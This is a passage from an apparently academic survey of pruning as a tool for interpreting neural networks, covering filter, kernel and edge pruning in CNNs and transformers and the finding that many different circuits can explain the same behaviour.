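These are modest reductions for someone who wants to look at every filter. The largest in the table is from 384 filters to 214, although the study's abstract describes "an order of magnitude fewer filters". Storage shrank by a factor of 8 to 21, depending on the layer, because Abbasi-Asl and Yu also deleted individual weights and stored the others more compactly, but this leaves the same number of filters to interpret. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* reports similar ratios for filter pruning in networks that researchers use to predict brain activity,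 which became between 1.2 and 2 times smaller.

### Are colour filters unimportant?

Abbasi-Asl and Yu then looked at which filters the method removed first. Of the first 20 from AlexNet's first layer, 15 were selective for colour, as were 14 of the first 20 from the second layer. They concluded that shape is often more important than colour for recognising objects.

Finding that 15 of the 20 removed filters were selective for colour is less surprising if such filters are common. If half of the 96 filters in the first layer were selective for colour, removing 20 at random would take out about 10 of them. A remaining filter that responds to diagonal lines may help the network find an object's outline, but it may also respond to fur or woven cloth. Cassano and colleagues cite research in which convolutional networks trained on ImageNet relied mainly on texture to recognise objects, whereas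 people relied on shape. The experiment may therefore be better evidence that AlexNet can do without colour than that it uses shape.

A filter can have a low CAR score for several reasons, including duplication. If two filters do the same job, as h₁ and h₂ do in the three-unit network, both can have a CAR of zero.

Abbasi-Asl and Yu looked for such duplicates by sorting the filters in AlexNet's second layer by eye into groups with similar preferred images. Pruning removed 103 of the 256 filters but tended to leave at least one in each group, which they took as a sign that it was removing redundant filters. This is weak evidence, because random pruning would do much the same. If each filter had a 40% chance of removal, a group of eight would lose all its members less than once in a thousand times. In the third layer, pruning removed four of eight filters for dog heads, which they also attributed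 to redundancy. But it removed 170 of that layer's 384 filters overall, or 44%, so the removal rate for dog-head filters was about average.

The filters that survived are more informative. Pruning removed none of the second layer's eight filters for diagonal patterns and none of its six for the opposite diagonal. Random pruning would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of sparing all 14. Among the layer's roughly 20 groups of filters, one or two striking results might occur by chance, but most diagonal filters in the third layer also survived. Filters therefore aren't dispensable just because several are similar. They may respond to slightly different positions or widths.

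Colour filters may have low scores because only a few classes need them. CAR averages over 1,000 classes, so a filter that improves accuracy by 10 percentage points on five classes raises the average by only 0.05 points. *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning*, a 2017 version of the study by Abbasi-Asl and Yu, supports this explanation. Most of the classes that the full network recognised better than the compressed one were associated with particular colours, such as the European fire salamander, the lorikeet and the spiny lobster.

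Retraining could also explain why some filters were dispensable. The numbers of filters removed from the second and third layers in this analysis match those for the retrained networks in the table. During retraining, Abbasi-Asl and Yu kept the compressed layer's filters fixed but let the other layers adjust, so later layers might have adjusted to work without the removed filters.

The architecture can also compensate for missing filters. ResNet-50 has shortcuts that carry activations around some of its layers. When Abbasi-Asl and Yu removed every filter from one such layer, accuracy fell by less than 15%, and by less than 5% after retraining. Even in LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, different sets of filters can give similar accuracy. CAR and a weight-based method each kept 8 of the 20 filters in the first layer, but only 4 filters were in both sets.

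Removing all the colour filters together and measuring the damage for each class could separate these causes. If the filters duplicate one another, removing them together would do far more damage than expected from the single removals. If only a few classes use them, the damage would be concentrated in those classes.

In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression* (2017), Abbasi-Asl and Yu scored each pair of filter and class by how much accuracy the network loses on that class when the filter is removed. They then described a filter by its highest- and lowest-scoring classes. For a filter in AlexNet's fifth layer that responds to smooth elliptical curves, the highest-scoring classes included steep arch bridges and soup bowls, and the lowest included mailbags and altars. Another filter mattered most for long, thin objects such as oboes and banjos.

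These descriptions agree with the images that activate the filters most. They also show that the network needs each filter to classify those objects, which the images alone can't show. But they cover only three filters, all among the most important in the layer. The score is also noisy because each class has 50 test images. A single image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points, so some of the top five classes out of 1,000 may be there by chance.

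### The connections behind one filter

A filter's preferred images show what it responds to but not how the earlier layers produce that response. Hamblin and colleagues delete kernels, keeping the weights frozen, to find the smallest part of the network that still produces the response.

They compared three versions of the first-order score, calculated from the chosen filter's response instead of the loss. ActGrad applies the score to the activations that a kernel produces, and SNIP applies it to the kernel's weights. FORCE recomputes the SNIP score as the network shrinks. For comparison, they also removed kernels by the size of their weights and at random. The networks were AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet-18 and a second AlexNet that they trained with a penalty pushing whole kernels and filters towards zero. In each network they chose 60 filters, pruned each filter's input kernels to 13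 different levels, and compared its responses to 2,000 images before and after pruning.

The three gradient-based scores performed about equally well, though ActGrad did slightly better in some cases. All three did better than weight size, because a kernel can have large weights but little effect on the chosen filter.

Some filters needed far fewer kernels than others. In the AlexNet trained with the penalty, Hamblin and colleagues tested all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers. With half of the relevant kernels left, every filter's responses had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals. With a fifth or fewer left, the results varied widely, but some filters kept a high correlation with only 0.1% of their kernels. (The measure is the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit whose responses are all half as strong as the originals gets a perfect score. The order of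 the responses survives, but later layers might not work properly with the weaker signal.)

In AlexNet, 12,864 kernels lead to filter 56 in the third convolutional layer. Hamblin and colleagues reduced them to 13, few enough to draw in a diagram with a picture of what each remaining channel responds to. The thickest lines suggest that the filter mainly detects a magenta dot to the right of centre, though the preferred image computed from the full network looks much more complicated. A person can follow 13 kernels from the pixels to the response, so this circuit is close to simulatable in Lipton's sense, but it only approximates one filter in an early layer.

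### Separating the meanings of one filter

The same method can test whether a polysemantic filter has one hidden meaning or several. Hamblin and colleagues found a filter in the penalised AlexNet that responded strongly to both terriers' faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. The two kinds of image may share a property that people don't notice, or the network may detect them in separate ways that both activate the same filter.

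They pruned the network once to preserve the responses to terriers and once to preserve those to cylinders. Each circuit preserved the response to its own category but lost the response to the other. If the filter detected a shared property, a circuit that worked for terriers should also have worked for cylinders. The two circuits used similar kernels in the first layer but increasingly different ones in later layers.

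Any two circuits chosen with different images might differ, so Hamblin and colleagues added a control. They mixed the terrier and cylinder images, split them at random into two halves, and pruned a circuit for each half. These circuits overlapped heavily, and each worked as well on the other half as on its own. The separation therefore depends on the categories, not just on using different images. This is good evidence for that filter. They report the same analysis for another filter, which responds to monkey faces and written text. But the training penalty may have made the terrier and cylinder circuits easier to separate than they would be in an ordinary network.

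A filter with one clear meaning can also consist of several circuits. Hamblin and colleagues tested a filter in AlexNet's fourth layer that seemed to detect concentric circles, using quarter-circle arcs of different sizes and angles. A circuit pruned to preserve the response to one arc still responded to larger and smaller arcs at the same angle, but not to arcs at other angles. Circuits for two different angles shared less than 10% of their kernels. Right-angled corners made the filter's response negative, and the researchers also used pruning to isolate circuits for this inhibition. The filter therefore seems to combine detectors for arcs at different angles with circuits that reduce its response to corners.

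*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes how to reduce a network to the units that matter for one class, which turns it into a detector for that class. With 90% fewer units in the higher layers, these detectors gave a positive result for 98.6% of the images in their class, but also for 11.0% of the others. If one image in ten belonged to the class, about half of the positive results would be wrong. A detector may need units that respond to other classes in order to reject images of them.

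### The channels behind one prediction

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, look for the channels behind the prediction for a single image x. They multiply the output of every channel by a gate λ and adjust the gates to minimise

L(f(x), f(x; λ)) + 0.05 · (λ₁ + λ₂ + …), with every λ ≥ 0

The first term measures how far the gated network's class probabilities are from the original ones. The second pushes the gates towards zero. All gates start at 1, and after 30 steps the method takes the best set of gates it has found that leaves the top prediction unchanged. The channels whose gates are above zero form the image's critical data routing path. The method doesn't use the image's true class, so it can also be applied to images the network misclassifies.

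On VGG-16, the paths contained 13.5% of the channels on average, or about 570 of 4,224. Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the channels with the smallest weights or the weakest activations, which left about 89% of the channels. But those methods stopped as soon as the prediction changed, so one unlucky deletion could end the search. They also couldn't adjust the remaining channels, whereas a gate can multiply a channel's output by any value up to 10. The gated network may therefore reach the right prediction with activations that never occurred when the full network processed the image.

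To test whether the full network needs these channels, Wang and colleagues removed some of them and left all the others in place. Removing the 1% of channels with the largest gates in each path, about five or six channels, lowered accuracy by 33.8 percentage points from 70.8%. Removing the entire path reduced accuracy to nearly zero. A mask alone doesn't provide this kind of evidence. Removing the same number of strongly active channels would be a useful comparison, because deleting any of those might do serious damage.

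The gates also contain information about the image. Wang and colleagues grouped images of the same class by their gates. Among the tench images, one group showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding it. Mechanical Turk workers compared these groups with groups based on the activations of VGG-16's last pooling layer. They found the gate-based groups more consistent in 52% of comparisons and the activation-based groups more consistent in 22%, and saw no difference in the rest.

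The gates also helped detect adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. In the early layers, the path for an altered photograph of a cat resembled the path for the original. In later layers, it moved towards the typical path of the class the attacker had chosen, such as "car wheel". A classifier given only the gates could rank an altered image above a genuine one about 90% of the time. This result doesn't show that the gates accurately describe how the network processed the images.

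### Units that were not active

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) object in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that pruning for one input can select units that had no part in the original prediction. They call a unit *dead* for an input if its activation is zero. Deleting other units can change the dead unit's weighted sum and make its activation nonzero, and the pruned network may then depend on it.

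A network with four hidden units shows how this happens. Two of them, p and g, receive the input x, and the other two, c and d, receive the outputs of p and g:

p = ReLU(x), g = ReLU(x)

c = ReLU(p), d = ReLU(p − 2g)

y = c + d

For x = 1, the units p, g and c are all 1. The sum for d is −1, so d is 0, and the output is 1. Suppose we want the smallest subnetwork with the same output under zero ablation. Keeping p and c works, and so does keeping p and d:

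| Units kept | p | g | c | d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p and c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| p and d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both subnetworks have two units and give exactly the right output, so a pruning objective based only on size and output scores them equally. But d contributed nothing when the full network processed this input. It is active in the last row only because g, which suppressed it, has been removed.

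To test how serious this problem could be, Khakzar and colleagues designed an algorithm that looks for such solutions. It repeatedly deletes the least relevant remaining active unit and recalculates the scores. On VGG-16, when 10% of the units were left, about 69% of them had been dead in the original computation. This shows what the pruning objective allows, not what a normal method would do. With Wang and colleagues' method, the figure was about 8% when the gates started at 1. Starting the gates at random values moved the paths further from the originally active units. The objection is therefore less damaging to the published method than to the idea that any small subnetwork with the right output explains the prediction.

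Khakzar and colleagues propose choosing units by their contribution to the output in the full network. One version uses the first-order score, and the other uses integrated gradients to approximate each unit's Shapley value. A dead unit scores zero in both. Unlike their worst-case algorithm, both versions calculate the scores once, before deleting anything. Recalculating scores during pruning helps find a small network that works, but that network may not use the computation that someone wants to explain.

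They tested the selected units in several ways:

- They generated an image that would strongly activate only the selected part of the network. For a photograph of figs, the result showed the figs. For most of the pruned paths, it showed nothing related to the photograph, although Wang and colleagues' method did better when its gates started at 1.
- They looked at the highest-ranked unit in the last convolutional layer. For a photograph of a bird, the unit chosen by contribution responded to features of a bird's eye, while the top units chosen by pruning responded to unrelated things.
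- They computed attribution maps from the gradient of the selected part alone. They evaluated these maps by deleting pixels, by deleting pixels and retraining the network, and by checking whether the maps changed when the weights were random. They report that calculating contributions for units improved the maps compared with calculating them directly for pixels.

The contribution-based methods exclude dead units by design, so the share of dead units is not an independent test of these methods. The generated images and attribution maps are better evidence. They show that the selected units carry information about the relevant pixels, but not how the units work together.

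Contribution scores can also miss units that matter. In the four-unit network, g has a first-order score of zero because d is well below its activation threshold, so a small change in g doesn't affect the output. But deleting g from the full network lets d become active and doubles the output to 2. A path consisting of p and c therefore leaves out part of the computation, g's suppression of d.

### When a filter's effects cancel

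Inhibition causes a related problem for every method that gives a filter a single score. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) instead measure the contribution of each path through a network, where a path is a chain of units with one from each layer. To score a path, they multiply the derivatives along it and add up the result as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the real image. The scores of all paths add up exactly to the change in the output. The scores of the paths through one convolutional channel add up to that channel's contribution, the quantity used by CODEC, another method from 2026.

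Liu and colleagues applied this to a small digit classifier with three hidden layers. One unit in the first layer was strongly active for images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3". Many of the 16,384 paths from the unit to that score made large contributions, but the positive and negative ones cancelled out. The positive and negative totals were each about as large as those for the "8" and "9" scores, on which the unit did have a substantial net effect.

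If a filter in an image classifier behaved like this, removing it might barely change the prediction, so it would look dispensable despite being strongly involved in the computation. Removing only the later units on the negative paths would raise the score. Measuring paths can reveal such cases, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Liu and colleagues' algorithm finds the strongest paths without checking the rest. They tested it on networks with up to 12 layers of 128 units, which have roughly 10²⁸ paths. Even their larger examples are much simpler than a list of all paths. A reader would still have to decide how many of the strongest paths make an adequate explanation.

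### Using explanations to choose what to prune

The methods above remove parts of a network to explain it, but an engineer can also use an explanation to decide what to remove. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is an attribution method that starts with the score for a class and passes it back through the layers. In its basic form, each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its sum. If a unit has a relevance of 6, and two units contributed 2 and 1 to its sum, they receive 4 and 2. The process normally continues to the pixels to produce an attribution map. It also assigns relevance to every unit on the way, so an engineer can add up each filter's relevance over a set of images and delete the filters with the lowest totals.

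Yeom and colleagues used LRP as a pruning criterion. According to Cassano and colleagues, this improved accuracy when there was little data for transfer (adapting a trained network to a new task). The improved accuracy doesn't show that people understood the pruned networks better, and there are reasons to expect that they might not.

The reliability of relevance scores depends on the explanation method used to compute them. Khakzar and colleagues cite research in which one variant of LRP produced the same attribution maps after the network's weights had been replaced by random ones. Scores with that weakness would be a poor guide to what the network had learned. Better scores would still measure how much a filter matters, not whether anyone can explain what it does or how it interacts with others. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about methods that find important units and then assemble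 them into a circuit, including recent pruning work by Hatefi and colleagues. The circuit may be easier to interpret than the full model, but these methods don't measure what each path through it contributes.

Pruning by relevance can even keep the filters that are hardest to interpret. Suppose half of the images show cats and half show cars. A polysemantic filter with a relevance of 0.3 on every image averages 0.3. A filter that responds only to cats, with a relevance of 0.4 on cats and 0 on cars, averages 0.2. The method would delete the cat filter first, although it is much easier to interpret.

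## Can pruning isolate the part of a network that performs one task?

Researchers have used pruning to look for the circuit that a language model uses to perform a whole task, such as working out which of two people received a gift. They usually freeze the model's weights and remove everything unnecessary for the task.

The models are transformers, whose attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a set of numbers called a query for the current token, and two more sets, a key and a value, for each token it can read from. It compares the query with each key to give each of those tokens a weight. Its output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its token's weight. A head that nearly always puts its weight on the previous word copies information from that word.

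### Attention heads with recognisable jobs

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied transformers that translate from English. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 48 heads in six layers. Before pruning anything, they looked for heads with a recognisable job and found three kinds:

- Positional heads put their largest weight on the same neighbouring position, either the word before or the word after, at least 90% of the time.
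- Syntactic heads link words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its object. In one English–Russian model, the best head for getting from a verb to its object was right 78% of the time. Always choosing the most common relative position would be right 41% of the time.
- One head in the first layer pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it picked the rarest token in 66% of the sentences that contained a reasonably uncommon one.

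They then put a gate on every encoder head, using Louizos's random gates, and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. On a standard translation dataset, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered the model's BLEU score of about 29.6 by 0.15. On subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, removing 44 heads lowered BLEU by 0.25. The heads with recognisable functions were pruned last. When the subtitle model had 17 heads left, they still performed every function on the list.

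The encoder's other weights also changed during this pruning. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder, which writes the translation, so that it could not take over the encoder heads' functions. But functions still moved within the encoder, and as heads disappeared, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations. The heads in the ten-head encoder may therefore do things that they didn't do in the original. The lack of such changes may also explain why Michel and colleagues, who removed heads without retraining, saw quality drop sharply once they had removed about 20% of the heads, although the two studies also used different models and different ways of choosing heads.

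A separate question is why so many heads are dispensable. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) treats successful head pruning as a sign of redundancy. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) examines a simplified model of attention in which the number of hidden features is known. With two modified forms of attention, pruning could remove all but about one head per feature, so a layer with 12 heads and 4 features could lose about 8 heads. The number of features in real language is unknown, so it can't be compared with the number of heads.

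### Learning a mask over the weights

A head is a large part, with tens of thousands of weights or more, and may do several things. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, searched for smaller parts of BERT. They wanted to know whether BERT already contained the ability to do tasks that its original training never asked for, such as labelling each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. The procedure works as follows:

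1. Freeze BERT's weights and attach a small output layer that turns its activations into labels.
2. Attach one of Louizos's random gates to each weight, or one gate to a group of weights such as a neuron's. A closed gate sets its weights to zero.
3. Train the gates and the output layer together to minimise the average loss on the labels plus λ times the average probability that a gate is not zero.

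4. Keep λ at zero for the first quarter of training, then raise it gradually, so that the search can find something that works before it has to make it smaller.

The results with random networks showed that a mask can create an ability as well as find one already there, so Cao and colleagues ran the same search on two copies of BERT with random weights. They kept the trained word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word before the first layer) in one copy and reset them in the other.

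| Task | Trained BERT | Random, embeddings kept | Fully random | Trained BERT, all weights retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 | 95.7 |
| Grammatical relations | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 | 89.9 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 | 93.7 |

A mask over random weights identified parts of speech almost as well as a mask over trained weights. Many words are nearly always the same part of speech, so the embeddings alone predict it well. For grammatical relations, the mask over trained weights scored more than 32 points higher, which is much better evidence that the weights had gained relevant information from training.

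Cao and colleagues measured the size of a subnetwork in two ways. They counted the bits needed to specify the mask. Masking neurons in BERT's 72 weight matrices takes 72 × 768 = 55,296 bits, but a 72-bit mask, which keeps or deletes whole matrices, still reached high accuracy on parts of speech and grammatical relations. They also measured the share of weights left in each layer after pruning as many weights as they could while staying within 10% of the accuracy of a fully retrained BERT. The remaining weights for parts of speech were concentrated in lower layers than those for grammatical relations, and the weights for names were concentrated in higher layers than both. In the random networks, the remaining weights were spread evenly across layers.

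The scores in the table measure agreement with the correct labels. They can't measure faithfulness to BERT's own answers, because BERT didn't label words before the researchers added the output layer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that BERT contains the ability to label words, but not that it uses this subnetwork to predict missing words, the task it was trained for.

### Testing one connection at a time

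Later researchers chose tasks that the model already performs and removed connections. Every component of a transformer adds its output to a running sum, so the input to component i is

y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁

where y₀ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of earlier heads and MLPs. Each term in the sum is a connection, or edge. A researcher can change what one head passes to a particular MLP and leave alone what it passes to everything else.

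In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search for the part of a network that performs a given task, which people had been doing by hand. One of their tasks uses prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, continues with 18 or a later year. Each prompt has a corrupted version in which the first year ends in 01, so almost any continuation makes sense. When the algorithm removes an edge, or connection between components, it replaces the value the edge carries with the value from the corrupted prompt, rather than with zero or a mean. The component really produces this replacement value, but it doesn't contain the information about 17.

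The search needs a score for how far the pruned model's predictions Q are from the full model's predictions P. Conmy and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)), over every possible next token t

It is zero when the predictions are identical. If the model gives two names probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the circuit gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37. The algorithm, ACDC, has four steps:

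1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save all the activations.
2. Start from the full network and visit its components in order, from the output back towards the input.
3. For each edge into the current component, substitute the corrupted value and recompute the KL divergence.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

On the task with years, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found by hand, and they included all five of its component types.

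This agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the settings. Conmy and colleagues varied τ and measured how well the algorithm separated edges in the hand-found circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.853, compared with 0.806 for a version of Cao and colleagues' masks and 0.693 for a version of Michel and colleagues' head scores. On another task, ACDC's score fell from 0.869 to 0.539 when they replaced removed edges with zeros instead of corrupted values. But in two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, zeros worked perfectly and corrupted values worked badly. The hand-found circuits are also an imperfect standard, because the people who found them may have included unnecessary edges and missed important ones.

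ACDC also tends to miss heads that lower the model's preference for the right answer. If that preference is the score, removing such a head raises it, so ACDC prunes the head. With KL divergence as the score, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. A circuit without them may perform the task but omit part of how the model performs it.

### Learning a mask over all connections

ACDC decides about each edge separately, and it is slow because every edge needs its own test. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead train a mask over all the edges at once. The edge from component j to component i has a gate z between 0 and 1, and the input to i becomes

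Σ (zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ), over every earlier component j

where ỹⱼ is the output of j on the corrupted prompt. If yⱼ is 3, ỹⱼ is 1 and the gate is at 0.25, the edge carries 1.5. The method, called Edge Pruning, then works like this:

1. Freeze the model's weights.
2. Adjust the gates by gradient descent to minimise the KL divergence from the full model, plus a penalty that pulls the share of removed edges towards a target.
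3. Raise the target gradually from zero.
4. Round every gate to 0 or 1, and test the resulting circuit on new examples.

A second set of gates can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once. Without these gates, the method had trouble reaching high sparsity.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Juana". The sentences followed 30 patterns. Each method removed 96.6% of the edges, leaving about 1,100. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge, much like the first-order scores for filters.

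| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

ACDC's circuit of this size imitated the model worse than choosing at random between the two names, which would give a divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning needed only 1.2% of the edges to match an ACDC circuit that kept 3.2%. The methods performed more similarly on simpler tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she", where interactions between edges may matter less. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits in the two compiled transformers, using zeros as the replacement values.

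Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 Small, with about 3.9 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit for prompts that contained only an instruction and another for prompts with three worked examples.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy of circuit | Accuracy of full model | Same answer as full model |
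|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82.00% | 90.00% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

The circuits' accuracies are within three percentage points of the full model's, but the last column shows that the circuits give a different answer for about one expression in ten. The circuits correct some of the model's mistakes and make new ones, and these changes partly cancel out in the accuracies. For explaining the model, agreement with its answers matters more than accuracy, because a circuit that gets an expression right can't be used to explain why the model got it wrong.

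The two circuits share 653 edges, or 62.7% of the edges in the smaller one. With only the shared edges, the model solved 72.5% of the instruction-only problems and 68.25% of those with worked examples, where guessing would get about half right. The model therefore seems to use much of the same circuitry for both kinds of prompt. Each run of the search took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

### From a list of edges to an explanation

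The algorithms above find circuits but don't explain how they work. Conmy and colleagues say that ACDC automates only the search, and that a researcher still has to work out what each component does. Hanna and colleagues did this by hand for the task with years, and found that early components identify the "17" in "1517" and late MLPs raise the probability of larger numbers. Someone who knows this can predict which components will respond to a new prompt, which they couldn't do from a list of 68 edges.

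Interpreting a circuit is much harder when it has a thousand edges. In the CodeLlama circuit, Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted a pair of attention heads. In an expression "a and b", the first head attends from "and" back to a. The second attends from b back to "and" and reads the first head's output there, so together the two could compute the value of the expression. The same pattern appears when a is a bracketed expression that the model has yet to evaluate. The researchers therefore conjecture that the model predicts the value of a, continues processing the expression, and checks the prediction later. They haven't tested this, and most of the circuit remains uninterpreted.

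A circuit for one task may also do other things. *NeuroSurgeon* (2023), which describes a software library for finding subnetworks, shows two masks for a small two-layer transformer, one trained to preserve addition and the other multiplication. The two subnetworks are almost identical in the first layer's MLP, so calling either one "the addition part" of that MLP would be misleading, and deleting it would probably damage both abilities.

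The roles of a circuit's parts are therefore worth checking in the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues deleted the edges of several GPT-2 circuits one at a time, once from the circuit and once from the whole network. Every edge that mattered to the network also mattered to the circuit, but some mattered only to the circuit, possibly because the full network has backups that the search left out. They advise researchers to confirm in the full model anything they learn from a circuit.

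### Splitting the weights into smaller parts first

Edge Pruning treats each MLP as one component, even if it does many different things. Masking individual neurons doesn't fully solve this problem, because a neuron can be polysemantic and connects to almost everything in the neighbouring layers. Another approach is to rewrite the weights in terms of more specialised parts before choosing which parts to keep.

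Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a weight matrix W by the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros:

W ≈ A · B

This puts a new layer of units between the inputs and outputs of W. Each unit reads from the few inputs where its column of A is nonzero and writes to the few outputs where its row of B is nonzero. In a matrix with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a unit that reads from 10 inputs and writes to 20 outputs has 30 connections, whereas one with no zeros would have 3,840. The method has four steps:

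1. Run some text through the model and record the inputs to W.
2. Choose A and B to reproduce W's outputs on those inputs as closely as possible, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries.
3. For a given task, rank the new units by a first-order estimate of how much each one favours the correct answer.
4. Keep the top k units and fix the others at their mean activations, then do the reverse.

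The last step tests sufficiency and necessity separately.

Yan and colleagues replaced one MLP matrix in each of several models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B. They used the same kinds of task as Bhaskar and colleagues, including those with names and years. They report that their circuits needed fewer connections and units than those from rival methods to reach the same sufficiency and necessity. Their method also used less than 1% of the data that the rival methods need to train their replacements. A control that used an exact factorisation without zeros didn't have the same advantage, so the advantage seems to come from the sparse connections.

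The circuit is part of the replacement A · B, though, not of W. The sufficiency and necessity scores compare the pruned replacement with the unpruned one. To compare methods fairly, Yan and colleagues required their replacements to have nearly the same prediction loss before pruning, but two networks with the same loss can compute their answers differently. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once, the errors accumulated and they had to retrain the nonzero entries, which makes the result harder to interpret as a description of the original model.

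*Parameter decomposition*, a related approach, writes the weights as a sum of simple components and trains a selector that picks the components needed for each input. A circuit is the set of selected components, so it can differ from one sentence to the next, whereas Yan and colleagues choose one set of units per task. They compared their method with VPD, a parameter decomposition method that Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026. The original version of VPD didn't imitate the single matrices closely enough for a fair comparison of circuits, so they used a version with a different training objective. Counting connections also favours a method built to limit them. The comparison is reasonable evidence that sparse factors give smaller wiring diagrams, but it doesn't show which method finds parts that people can interpret more easily.

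### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Pruning can find more than one circuit for the same task. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning 12 times per task on GPT-2 Small with different random seeds. The circuits for each task were almost equally large and faithful, but their edges differed. For most pairs of circuits, the shared edges made up 50–70% of the two circuits' combined edges, counting each shared edge once. At 60%, two circuits of 1,000 edges each would share 750.

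In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made this a general objection to circuit research. They trained networks small enough that they could list every possible circuit. The first had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They tried deleting every combination of units and connections and found 85 circuits that still gave the right answer every time.

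They then counted the possible interpretations of each circuit. An interpretation assigns every unit a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with the unit's activations. The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

A network with two hidden units shows how one circuit can have several interpretations:

p = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), q = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)

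y = 3p − 2q

| Inputs that are 1 | p | q | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Two interpretations of p and q fit every row of the table. In the first, p detects "at least one" (p is 1 or more) and q detects "both" (q is 3). In the second, p detects "both" (p is 2) and q detects "at least one" (q is 1 or more). The output is "at least one, and not both" in either case, but the roles of the two units are exchanged.

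A causal test can separate these two interpretations. Suppose we run the network with one input on, but give p the value it has when both are on. Then y = 3 · 2 − 2 · 1 = 4, which counts as a "yes" if the cut-off is 0.5. On the first interpretation, p still means "at least one" and q still means "not both", so the answer should be yes. On the second, p now means "both", so the answer should be no. The network's answer is yes, so the second interpretation fails, while the first passes every swap of this kind.

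Méloux and colleagues also used such swaps. They started from a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of units whose activations could represent its intermediate steps, so that every swap had the predicted effect. This didn't produce a unique answer either. They tested only two algorithms for XOR in the first network, and both passed perfectly. In total, the two algorithms could be placed in the network in 159 different ways.

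When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, taken separately, contained 3,209 circuits that each performed those layers' part of the task perfectly. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so if the whole network has one valid circuit, it has at least 3,209.

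### Stricter tests, or several valid explanations

One response is to set stricter criteria for circuits. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They are more hopeful about tests that require a circuit to reproduce the behaviour and also require a causal reason for excluding everything else. In the three-unit network with two copies of x₁, these tests would reject a circuit with only one copy, because the network still works when that copy is deleted. The smallest circuit that passes would contain both. An explanation might also have to account for all the activations a unit can have, not just those that fit a convenient label.

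The other response is to accept several explanations and judge each by its use. Méloux and colleagues point to physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. Any faithful circuit may be good enough for predicting what a model will do on similar inputs, but a single circuit is less useful for changing the model. To remove an ability, an engineer needs a method that finds every sufficient circuit, because the model keeps the ability if even one remains.

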